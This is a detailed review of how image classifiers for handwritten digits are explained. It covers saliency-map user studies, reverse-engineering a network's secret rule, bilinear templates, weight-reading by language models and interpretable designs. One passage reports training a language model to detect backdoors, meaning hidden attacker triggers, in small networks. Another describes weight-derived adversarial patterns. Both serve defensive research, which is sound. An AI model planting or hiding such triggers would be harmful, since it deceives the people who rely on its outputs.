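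People still valued the explanations. They said they would give up a model with explanations only for one that was more accurate by 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 points in high-risk ones. Taken literally, this means that for a high-risk job they would choose an explained linear digit classifier that is 92.5 per cent accurate over an unexplained convolutional network that is 99.22 per cent accurate. Participants rated their understanding of the method lower after learning their scores.

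### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict a network's answers, a question that also makes sense for digits. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers, either with or without heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images. These came without heat maps, so participants had to rely on something general they had learned about the network.

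Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 240 for each of three tasks. The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which lay people cannot easily do. The third often confused two species of fox. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the networks' answers were wrong, so participants could not do well just by naming the animal. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's answer in the last session.

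| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

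Over the three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky network's output. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with leaves, but less. No method helped with foxes. This is some of the best evidence that saliency maps can be useful, because the comparison with an unrelated map rules out the possibility that any coloured picture would have helped by holding people's attention.

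Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods would help. Some of the methods that helped least with huskies and leaves had among the best scores. Colin and colleagues' explanation for the failure on foxes is close to Whitten and colleagues' complaint that saliency maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. Consistent with this, methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

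Highlighted spots may be somewhat easier to interpret in images of digits, since each spot contains either ink or background. A map that marks the top of a 4 suggests that the network checks whether the top is open, but it doesn't show whether the slope or thickness of the strokes also matters. A contrastive explanation can add detail by showing which extra ink would turn the 4 into a 9. However, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports two user studies in which people made such changes themselves. Their edits were larger than the minimum and brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. The minimal edits that programs find may therefore be harder for people to interpret.

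### Reviews and recent trials

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) covers 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who had none. Maps improved some aspect of performance in 26 of those 47 studies, had no effect on some aspect in 33, and did harm in 14. These counts overlap because one study can have several outcomes, and they do not measure the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

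The benefits depended mainly on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find out that a network relied on something it should not, as with the huskies. Müller counts Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog classifiers as a success of this kind, though Adebayo and colleagues thought the maps were of limited value. Maps seldom helped people classify images themselves, whether the images showed everyday objects or were medical scans read by specialists. The exception was teaching, where maps helped people learn to tell similar categories apart. Maps might also help an English speaker learn Kannada digits, but Ford and Keane tested judgement rather than learning.

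More recent work has not changed this picture much. Raees and Papangelis review 22 studies. Seven found that an intervention, such as an explanation, improved correct reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all the studies used novices.

Plain-language explanations, which Whitten and colleagues want for digits, can have the same problem as heat maps. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with the help of an AI's predictions, and some also read explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. People who saw only the predictions could already tell good ones from bad to some extent.

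Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested without human participants whether the maps contained information that could help detect errors. They evaluated 303,768 decisions by each of two chest X-ray classifiers at three sites, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence never raised the area under its curve by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, concentration on the relevant area was associated with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another. A radiologist might notice something in the maps that this measure misses, but Chapagai and colleagues recommend using the classifier's confidence to monitor errors.

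## Working out what a digit network does from its weights

Most of the methods so far explain one decision at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for a global explanation, by taking a trained network apart and trying to describe the procedure its weights carry out. Burrell examined a small digit network's hidden units one by one and found no recognisable strokes. With better tools, two researchers have since recovered the rule an MNIST network had learned, although the network did not tell the ten digits apart.

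### A network with a secret rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made up a rule that divides the MNIST images into two classes of about equal size. He trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and it classified 95.58 per cent of the test images correctly. Casper then published the network, kept the rule secret, and challenged others to work out what it was. A winning entry also had to explain how the network applied the rule and give evidence for the explanation. As hints, he said one sentence was enough to describe the rule and supplied an image of a handwritten 1 that might help.

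Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in these steps:

1. The network has two logits, and only the difference between them affects its answer. The layer before the logits has 200 units. By subtracting each unit's weight for class 0 from its weight for class 1, they found how strongly the unit pushes the answer towards class 1.
2. Each image produces 200 values in this layer, which make it a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which such points spread out most. Two directions covered about 90 per cent of the spread, and when plotted along them the images formed a V. Images of class 0 were at the corner and images of class 1 along the two arms.
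3. For each unit, a program searched for an image that made the unit's value as high as possible, a technique called feature visualisation. Many of the resulting pictures resembled a 1 or the negative of a 1, with black and white swapped. Units of the first type pushed images along one arm of the V, and units of the second type pushed them along the other.
4. They added the hint image to the plot and found that it lay further out on one arm than any other image. Its negative lay in the direction of the other arm.
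5. They tried out formulas for similarity to the hint image until one separated the classes cleanly.

The formula compares an image $x$, with brightness from 0 to 255, with the hint image $c$, with brightness from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

An image belongs to class 0 if $s$ is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise.

Ink on the hint's 1 raises $s$, and ink anywhere else lowers it. Let $D$ be the amount of ink off the 1 minus the amount on it, counted in fully white pixels. If we treat the hint as purely black and white, class 0 contains the images with $D$ between about 61 and 136. A thin stroke in the right place has a $D$ below this range and a fat 0 has one above it, so both are in class 1.

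Casper confirmed the solution. The formula gave the same label as the network for 96.2 per cent of images. The true rule would agree with the network on 95.58 per cent of the test images, because that is the network's accuracy. This agreement therefore suggests that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found the rule, or something very close to it, but not that they could predict the network's mistakes.

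The evidence about how the network applies the rule comes from experiments on the 200 units. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn classified 48 of them as detectors of the 1, 31 as detectors of its negative, and 121 as idle. All the active units push towards class 1, so the network outputs class 0 when none of them responds strongly.

To test this, they switched off one group of detectors at a time. Setting the values to zero did not work, because the detectors of the negative have values below zero when not responding. They therefore set each detector to its lowest value for any image in the dataset. For images that resembled the negative, switching off the 31 detectors of the negative reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while switching off the other 48 made almost no difference. For images that resembled the 1, the results were reversed.

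They also ran a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces the values of all the units at once with values from other images. An idle unit can take its value from any image. A detector that should not respond to the current image takes its value from another image to which it should not respond, and one that should respond takes its value from an image with nearly the same $s$. If the explanation is right, these swaps should not change the network's answers. The network kept 93 to 94 per cent of its labels, so the explanation missed something that affects about 6 per cent of them.

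This is a global explanation, far simpler than the network and tested on its internal workings. But Casper's network was much easier to explain than a digit recogniser. It had only two classes, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn knew that a short rule existed and had the exact template from the hint. Nobody knows of a one-sentence rule for telling the ten handwritten digits apart. The explanation also starts at the 200-unit layer and does not describe how the convolutional filters before that layer measure similarity to the template.

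### Stroke templates in a bilinear network

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, made the problem easier by changing the network. They replaced the ReLU layer with a bilinear layer, in which each unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. The logit for digit $d$ is then

$$z_d(x) = \sum_a u_{d,a}\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q_d\, x,$$

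where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the two sets of weights of unit $a$, and $u_{d,a}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the logit. The matrix $Q_d$ has an entry for each pair of inputs, which gives the effect of their being bright together. An expression of this kind is called a quadratic form. A ReLU network has no single matrix like this, because different images switch on different units.

Every such matrix can be written in terms of its eigenvectors $t_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which turns the logit into a sum of squares:

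$$z_d(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(t_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector can be drawn as a picture the size of the image, so it works as a template. The network's calculation is exactly equivalent to multiplying the image by each template pixel by pixel, adding up the results and squaring the total. Templates with positive eigenvalues count for the digit, and those with negative eigenvalues count against it. Because the total is squared, an image can match either the positive or the negative areas of a template, but matches with both cancel.

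For a small example, take a unit that outputs $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 only if both pixels are white. Its sum of squares is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The first template adds to the output for ink in either pixel, and the second subtracts from it when the two pixels differ. For the image (1, 1), the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 0. For (1, 0), the first adds ¼ and the second subtracts ¼, so they cancel.

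The templates of the MNIST network are fairly easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the two most important positive templates match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative templates are harder to interpret, but one responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. The main negative template for 4 responds to ink in the gap, which would probably turn the digit into a 9. Unlike an attribution with a black baseline, this template shows directly that such ink counts against a 4.

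The network has 512 templates for each digit, but few of them matter. Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. A few dozen pictures therefore describe nearly everything the network uses to classify digits, much as ten pictures do for a linear classifier.

Retraining is also less of a problem than it was with Burrell's hidden units. The matrix $Q_d$ is a sum over all the units, so their order has no effect on the templates. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same design several times, the main templates had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

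The templates can also be used to explain individual answers in words. Pearce and colleagues discuss a 2 that the network misread as a 7. Its top stroke was flatter and its slanted stroke steeper than in most 2s, so it matched the main template for 7 better than the templates for 2. In another case, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive templates for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network got it right because the negative templates counted against 5 less than against 6 or 8. These are the kind of plain reasons Whitten and colleagues ask for, and they come from the weights. But two examples cannot show how often such clear reasons are available.

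Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on Casper's rule. They decomposed the difference between its two logits and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the target 1. They needed neither the images nor the hint. The rule suits this type of network unusually well, however. In the simplified version above, an image belongs to class 1 when

$$(D - 98)^2 > 37^2,$$

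approximately, which is already a squared template compared with a threshold. The subtraction of 98 helps to explain why the network needed biases for this task, although the digit network worked well without them.

To check that the templates affect the network's answers, Pearce and colleagues used them to design attacks. They calculated patterns from the weights alone and added them to images of digits to make the network read a 3. Each pattern was designed to activate one template without affecting the other main ones, and it did not look like a 3. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. In a network trained without added noise, the templates also showed that the network relied on pixels at the edge of the image, where fewer than 1 per cent of digits have any ink. A pattern confined to those pixels could also fool that network.

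The noise also mattered for the explanation. Templates from networks trained without noise focused on stray pixels, and the templates looked more like digits as the noise increased. Even with noise, nothing guarantees that each template stands for a single idea, such as one stroke.

The method's biggest limitation is that it needs a bilinear layer. It does not work on Casper's original network, as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, and it would not work on the convolutional ReLU networks that hold the MNIST records. In a deeper bilinear network, they would also need to know what each layer's outputs mean before they could interpret its templates. They converted a 1.1-billion-parameter language model to bilinear layers by gradually removing a nonlinear step during further training, which made its predictions slightly worse. But if someone converted a digit recogniser this way, the templates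 would explain the converted network, not the original.

### A stricter standard of understanding

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of much smaller networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, offered as test cases for understanding a network completely. One group finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The centre defines an explanation of a network's performance as a way to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than by running it on examples and counting the correct answers.

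Such an estimate can be very crude. Someone who knew only that a network chooses among ten answers could put its accuracy at 10 per cent. The centre therefore measures how much about the network remains surprising, in bits. A fact that had a 1 in $2^k$ chance of being true costs $k$ bits. The total is

$$\text{surprise} = \text{facts used in the explanation} + \text{accuracy, given the explanation}.$$

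Understanding is full if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The idea is that training creates unlikely coincidences among the weights that make the network accurate. An explanation that has to list more coincidences than training could have created has probably missed a simpler reason for them.

The smallest network the centre describes takes two numbers and picks the lower one, which is the second largest of two. It has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Because it uses ReLUs, the difference between its logits is a simple linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. The explanation has the following costs:

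- Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, costs 14 bits.
- Checking which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- In the other two regions the coefficients are equal to within one part in $2^{11}$, which costs 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. The explanation gives the error rate almost exactly, so it leaves hardly any further surprise. The centre considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits, and counts the network as fully understood.

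| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy (%) | How well the centre understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | Partly |

Going through the regions one by one doesn't work for the network with 432 parameters. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation, so the list would soon take up more bits than the weights. The centre's researchers instead looked for units whose function they could recognise. They found one that approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others that use the largest number with a different one left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But it has 22 hidden units, while the trained network has 16, and they could work out only five of the trained network's units. Most of the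 other 11 have many strong connections, and the errors in the approximations add up.

The small convolutional digit network described earlier has about 80 times as many parameters as this one, so by the centre's standard, researchers are a very long way from understanding it. However, most people want much less from an explanation. A person could know which strokes a network responds to, and correctly predict its answers on altered digits, without being able to calculate its accuracy. The standard is also difficult to apply to handwriting. The inputs in AlgZoo are random numbers from a known bell curve, so a network's accuracy on them is a well-defined mathematical quantity. For MNIST, someone would first need a mathematical description of how people write digits.

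The centre itself now mostly works towards an easier goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) set out the conjecture in *Competing with sampling* that reasoning from the weights can always estimate a network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports estimates that beat sampling for untrained networks with random weights and wide layers, but expects trained networks to be much harder. A stronger conjecture, that reasoning can always do strictly better than sampling, turned out to be false, though the original remains open. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

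### Language models that read weights

Language models may be able to interpret networks with thousands of weights, which people cannot follow. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game. Without any tools, Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) reports that, across the experiments, Astra named the right game for all four game-playing networks and the right shape for all three networks that draw shapes. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a much smaller model, so the ability is not limited to the largest models.

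The task was easier than it sounds. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that the prompt labelled the network's inputs, using names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that the first layer connects directly to squares of the game's grid. Three lines of code turn those weights into a heat map from which a person could probably guess most of the games. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that four correct games and three correct shapes are very few cases.

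Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a test closer to digit recognition. The test gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, all the weights of convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names. One classifier recognised Japanese characters with 97.84 per cent accuracy. Claude correctly inferred that its images were grey strokes on a dark background, although the prompt described them as colour images, but wrongly concluded that the dataset was MNIST.

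Claude made a worse mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. It described the images as photographs of animals and labelled the output for trees "frog", which is a class in CIFAR-10, a much better-known dataset. Ahmed also changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it labelled them as animals because animals normally have those positions.

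Claude therefore extracted some correct facts from the weights, then interpreted them using prior knowledge of famous datasets. MNIST is so famous that a language model's correct description of an MNIST network would be weak evidence that it had worked out the network's function from its weights. Shuffling the ten outputs and asking which one stands for 7 would be a better test. Ahmed's results are also limited because he tested most configurations only once and used a different model from Takehi and colleagues. It may also be unreasonable to expect a model to trace 125,000 weights without a calculator, and one that could run code might do much better.

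Language models can learn to simulate a tiny network from its weights if ordinary code does part of the calculation. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When it had to simulate a block of several steps at once, its accuracy stalled at 45 per cent, a level it could reach without using the weights. When ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and linked the other steps together, accuracy on new networks rose to 99 per cent. But a simulation only reproduces what the network does, so it is not yet an explanation. Kabra and colleagues also trained a language model to answer questions about unusual patterns in the weights. It could often detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a network to an answer chosen by an attacker. At a setting that caught 94 per cent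 of one kind of backdoor, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks.

A language model can also write the weights of a digit network. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network without fitting them to the data. Claude started with line detectors at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits, then added detectors for features such as loops, corners and the ends of strokes. After each of 50 attempts, it received the network's errors on 10,000 training images. Three runs reached 88.3 to 91.3 per cent accuracy on the test images. A convolutional network can therefore recognise most digits from features that people can name. But these networks are less accurate than a linear classifier, which reaches 92.5 per cent, and they do not show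 whether a trained network uses similar features.

### Ordinary networks above 99 per cent

Nobody appears to have published a full account of an ordinary network that recognises the ten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Methods that come with proofs are at an earlier stage. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches a network for circuits, which are small parts that account for its behaviour, and proves properties of them. Its MNIST network has hidden layers of 13 and 11 units and is 95.20 per cent accurate.

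*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) gives a partial account of LeNet. It trained a version with more than 99 per cent accuracy and worked out which units count for or against each digit. It then tested these roles by changing the units' values. Changing the units that count against a digit should make the network stop recognising it, and changing those that count for it should make the network identify other digits as that one. Such experiments can show that a unit influences the answer in the expected direction, but not what in the image makes the unit respond, so they cannot explain why LeNet classified a particular image as a 7.

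*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) looks for rules that link the values of a network's units to what the image shows. A rule might be that the image is a 3 if one unit is above 7 and another is below 2. When the rules for MNIST apply, they are correct 99.63 per cent of the time on average. But they cover only 60.30 per cent of the images they should, and the rule for 7 covers just 52.87 per cent. They have 23 conditions on average, which is a lot for a person to keep in mind. Several also include a threshold for the unit in the third layer with the same number as the digit. If those units are the network's logits, the rule for 3 partly amounts to saying that the image is a 3 when the network's score for 3 is high.

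## Digit recognisers built to explain themselves

Reverse engineering has not yet fully explained an ordinary digit network. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should avoid this problem by building models they can understand.

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that any explanation that doesn't match everything the original model computes is wrong somewhere, while one that did match would be an understandable copy that could replace the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, its user can't tell which decisions belong to the other 10 per cent. Her example for images is a pair of saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so neither shows why the network chose "Siberian husky".

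The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves small models, such as LIME's linear formula. It doesn't apply to an explanation that states a single fact. For example, VeriX can prove that no small change to certain pixels will alter the network's answer. That fact is much simpler than the network, but it holds without exception.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict reoffending about as well. She is more cautious about images, because she says interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision. She claims only that designers can build in some forms of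 it without losing accuracy.

She does offer a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. If many models with different predictions fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. This gives some hope at 97 or 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, which several very different kinds of model reach. It gives much less near the record, because two recognisers that each miss at most 20 of the 10,000 test images can disagree on at most 40, so their predictions hardly differ.

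Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, replies that the leading vision systems are still deep networks, and that attempts to compress such networks into simpler, equally accurate models usually fail. He agrees that nobody has rigorously established the trade-off, but sees a lot of evidence for it.

Whether digit recognisers can be explained makes little practical difference. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions but lists handwriting recognition as low-stakes. Digits are still a good test of Elton's point because people have built many kinds of interpretable recogniser for MNIST.

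### Votes from named properties

Whitten and colleagues built theirs to give reasons in plain words. It works as follows:

1. Ten programs each process the image to bring out one property: strokes, circles, crossings, ellipses, ellipses and circles together, endpoints, enclosed regions, lines, corners, or the convex hull, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the character.
2. A separate classifier for each property looks at the processed image and votes for a character.
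3. Each vote counts according to how well that classifier has recognised that character in the past.
4. The character with the highest total wins, and the program writes a sentence naming the properties that voted for it.

An optional eleventh classifier works on the original image, and Whitten and colleagues count it as unexplained.

They measure past performance by multiplying four numbers:

$$E = \text{precision} \times \text{accuracy} \times \text{recall} \times \text{specificity}.$$

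For the letter S, precision is the share of a classifier's S votes that are right, and recall is the share of real S's that it finds. Specificity is the share of other characters that it does not call S, and accuracy is the share of all characters that it correctly sorts into S or not S.

Their worked example is a handwritten S from EMNIST, a dataset that adds letters to the digits. The eleven classifiers split their votes four ways:

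| Answer | Classifiers that voted for it | Total weight | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Stroke, endpoint, line, corner, original image | 2.391 | 86.9 |
| 1 | Circle, crossing, ellipse-circle, enclosed region | 0.2106 | 7.66 |
| E | Convex hull | 0.1067 | 3.88 |
| n | Ellipse | 0.0406 | 1.48 |

The confidence is an answer's share of the total weight. For S this is

$$\frac{2.391}{2.391 + 0.2106 + 0.1067 + 0.0406} \approx 0.87,$$

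which Whitten and colleagues give as 86.9 per cent. The classifier for the original image supplied 0.8385 of the 2.391. The named properties supplied the other 1.5524, so the explainability score is 1.5524 / 2.391, or 64.9 per cent. The program then reports high confidence in an S "due to the stroke, corner, endpoint, and line properties".

The sentence leaves out the original-image classifier, which had the largest single weight, though this matters little here because S would have won without it. A bigger problem appears when Whitten and colleagues weight the same votes by recall alone, which changes the answer to 1, with 51.7 per cent confidence against 43.5 for S. The sentence then lists the enclosed region, circle, ellipse-circle and crossing properties as the reasons. Neither a 1 nor an S has an enclosed region, so the enclosed-region classifier presumably voted for 1 because it found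 none, and it votes that way for about two thirds of all characters. Readers cannot tell from the sentence whether a property was present or missing. Even so, the wrong answer has an explainability of 100 per cent, compared with 72.4 for the correct one.

On MNIST, the ten property classifiers together are 95.5 per cent accurate, or 96.1 per cent if they output probabilities instead of single votes. Adding the unexplained classifier raises this to as much as 98.0 per cent. In the same project's slides, a plain network of the same type reaches 98.3 per cent alone, so the property classifiers do not seem to improve its accuracy.

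The property classifiers are also opaque. Each is either a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units or a support vector machine, which compares the image with many stored examples. If the processed images keep their original size, each network has 118,282 parameters and the ten together have almost 1.2 million, about 34 times as many as the small convolutional network described earlier.

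The design does provide some faithful information. The endpoint classifier receives only what the endpoint program leaves in the image, so its vote cannot depend on anything else. But the sentences, like saliency maps, do not explain why the evidence supports a particular digit. For example, "endpoint" could refer to the number of endpoints, their positions, or a missing endpoint.

### Rules, trees and templates

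Other designers try to make the calculation itself readable. *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) uses rules that set a permitted brightness range for each of many pixels. A rule for 7 applies only if every listed pixel is within its range. The program starts with very narrow rules and merges two rules for the same digit whenever the merged rule admits no training image of another digit. It then drops redundant rules and any ranges that make no difference.

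For all ten digits, the result is 2,534 rules containing 1.43 million ranges, or about 564 per rule, with 94.4 per cent accuracy. The rules apply to only 70.21 per cent of the test images. For the rest, the program finds the training images that match the new one on the most pixels and classifies it by a vote among their labels.

A single range is easy to understand, but 564 ranges are too many to keep in mind. The rules in Snyder and colleagues' model contain 2.86 million numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each range. The small convolutional network has 34,826 parameters and makes about a seventh as many errors. Snyder and colleagues say their model is much smaller than VGG-16, which has 138.4 million parameters but is a network for photographs.

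The rules are much easier to read when they separate only two digits. To tell 2s from 7s, Snyder and colleagues needed an average of 44 rules with 749 ranges in total, about 17 per rule, and reached 98.87 per cent accuracy. They describe this pair as difficult, but Hajnal found that a single linear rule can separate the training images without error.

A decision tree shortens the explanation by using only a few of its parts for any one image. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree in which each question is a filter the size of the whole image. At node $i$, the probability of going right is

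$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how decisive the node is. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The tree answers with the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

With eight levels, the tree was at most 94.45 per cent accurate. Frosst and Hinton then raised its accuracy to 96.76 per cent by training it on a mixture of the true labels and the predictions of a convolutional network that was 99.21 per cent accurate. They use the tree in place of the network, so the tree's filters explain its own answers, not the network's.

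An explanation consists of the eight filters between the top of the tree and the chosen leaf. Some filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree, for example, one node only has to distinguish 3 from 8, and its filter detects ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed.

Those eight filters are not always enough to explain why a leaf was chosen. Suppose the first node gives the right branch a probability of 0.6 and the left branch 0.4. If the next node on the right splits evenly, each leaf there gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the next node on the left gives one leaf a probability of 0.9, that leaf gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is chosen. The chosen leaf is on the left, even though the first filter gave the right branch a higher probability, because of the even split at the right-hand node, which is not on the path to that leaf. A higher $\beta$ makes such cases rarer.

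Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, built a network from templates that can shift and tilt slightly. A template $t$ has 32 poses, which are small learned distortions $L_p$, and its score for an image is that of the best-fitting pose:

$$\max_p \; x \cdot L_p(t).$$

His main example separates 3s from 5s, a pair that no linear rule can separate. It has about 5,000 parameters and four layers:

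- The first layer treats brightness below 0.365 as off, above 0.556 as on, and anything between as undecided.
- The second checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line, using small filters in 32 rotations.
- The third compares the result with eight templates, four for each digit.
- The fourth chooses 3 if one of the templates for 3 fits well and those for 5 fit badly, and the reverse for 5.

This network is about 99.5 per cent accurate, and about 92 per cent accurate when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.3. Satkiewicz had found that the templates were easy to fool when applied directly to the image. He looked at which poses matched the altered digits, traced the problem to large changes in brightness, and designed the first two layers to remove it. Being able to read the network had a practical benefit here, though the person reading it was its own designer.

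The version for all ten digits has 50 smaller templates and about 20,000 parameters, and is about 98 per cent accurate. Its last layer is an ordinary weighted sum in which only a few templates have large positive weights for each digit. When Satkiewicz added up the templates with those weights, the result looked like the digit. This is one of the most readable recognisers here, but he describes the ten-digit results as preliminary.

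A Tsetlin machine applies logical rules to images in which every pixel is either black or white. *Drop Clause* (2021) explains how it works. Each rule, or clause, lists pixels that must be white and pixels that must be black. Half the clauses vote for an answer and half against it. The convolutional version checks each clause on every small patch of the image and counts the clause as true if at least one patch satisfies it. A clause can also specify the patch's position, so one might require a white bar with black beneath it in the upper half of the image.

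*The Tsetlin Machine* (2018) reports an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent on MNIST with 40,000 clauses, 4,000 for each digit. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) reports a best result of 99.4 per cent, slightly higher than the small convolutional network's accuracy. Every clause is still a rule that a person can read.

Clauses also avoid the problem of missing ink. They can require a pixel to have no ink, so the gap in an open 4 can count as evidence. But thousands of clauses are too many to read. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) condenses them into one picture per image, with red where the clauses require ink and blue where they forbid it. The colour is stronger where a pixel occurs in more clauses. The picture has much the same weakness as a saliency map, because it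 doesn't show which pixels have to occur together, and that is what makes a clause more than a list of pixels.

### Prototype digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, designed a network that compares each image with 15 typical digits. An encoder with four convolutional layers turns the image into 40 numbers. The network measures how far these are from 15 learned sets of 40 numbers, the prototypes, and calculates the logit of digit $d$ as

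$$z_d = \sum_{j=1}^{15} W_{dj}\,\|f(x) - p_j\|^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the encoded image, $p_j$ a prototype and $W_{dj}$ a weight. A decoder, trained at the same time, turns each prototype back into a picture. Training also rewards prototypes for being close to real digits, so most of the pictures look like handwriting.

The network uses the weights to rule out digits. The prototype that looks like a 7 has a weight of −22.36 for the digit 7, so each unit of squared distance from it lowers the logit for 7 by 22.36. An image of a 6 is far from this prototype, so the network rules out 7. For one test image of a 6, the three closest prototypes were the three that look like 6s, and the network gave 6 a probability of 99.99 per cent.

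The network was 99.22 per cent accurate. Li and colleagues also trained two similar networks without the prototypes, which reached 99.23 and 99.24 per cent. The network with prototypes misclassified one or two more images in 10,000, a difference well within chance. This is the best evidence from digit recognition for the view of Rudin, who co-wrote the paper.

However, a person can read only the last step. The encoder is an ordinary convolutional network, so the prototypes show which typical digit the network rates as similar to an image but not which strokes make them similar. Rudin says that explanations of this kind are the model's actual computations, which is true of the distances and weights, but the 40 numbers they depend on remain unexplained.

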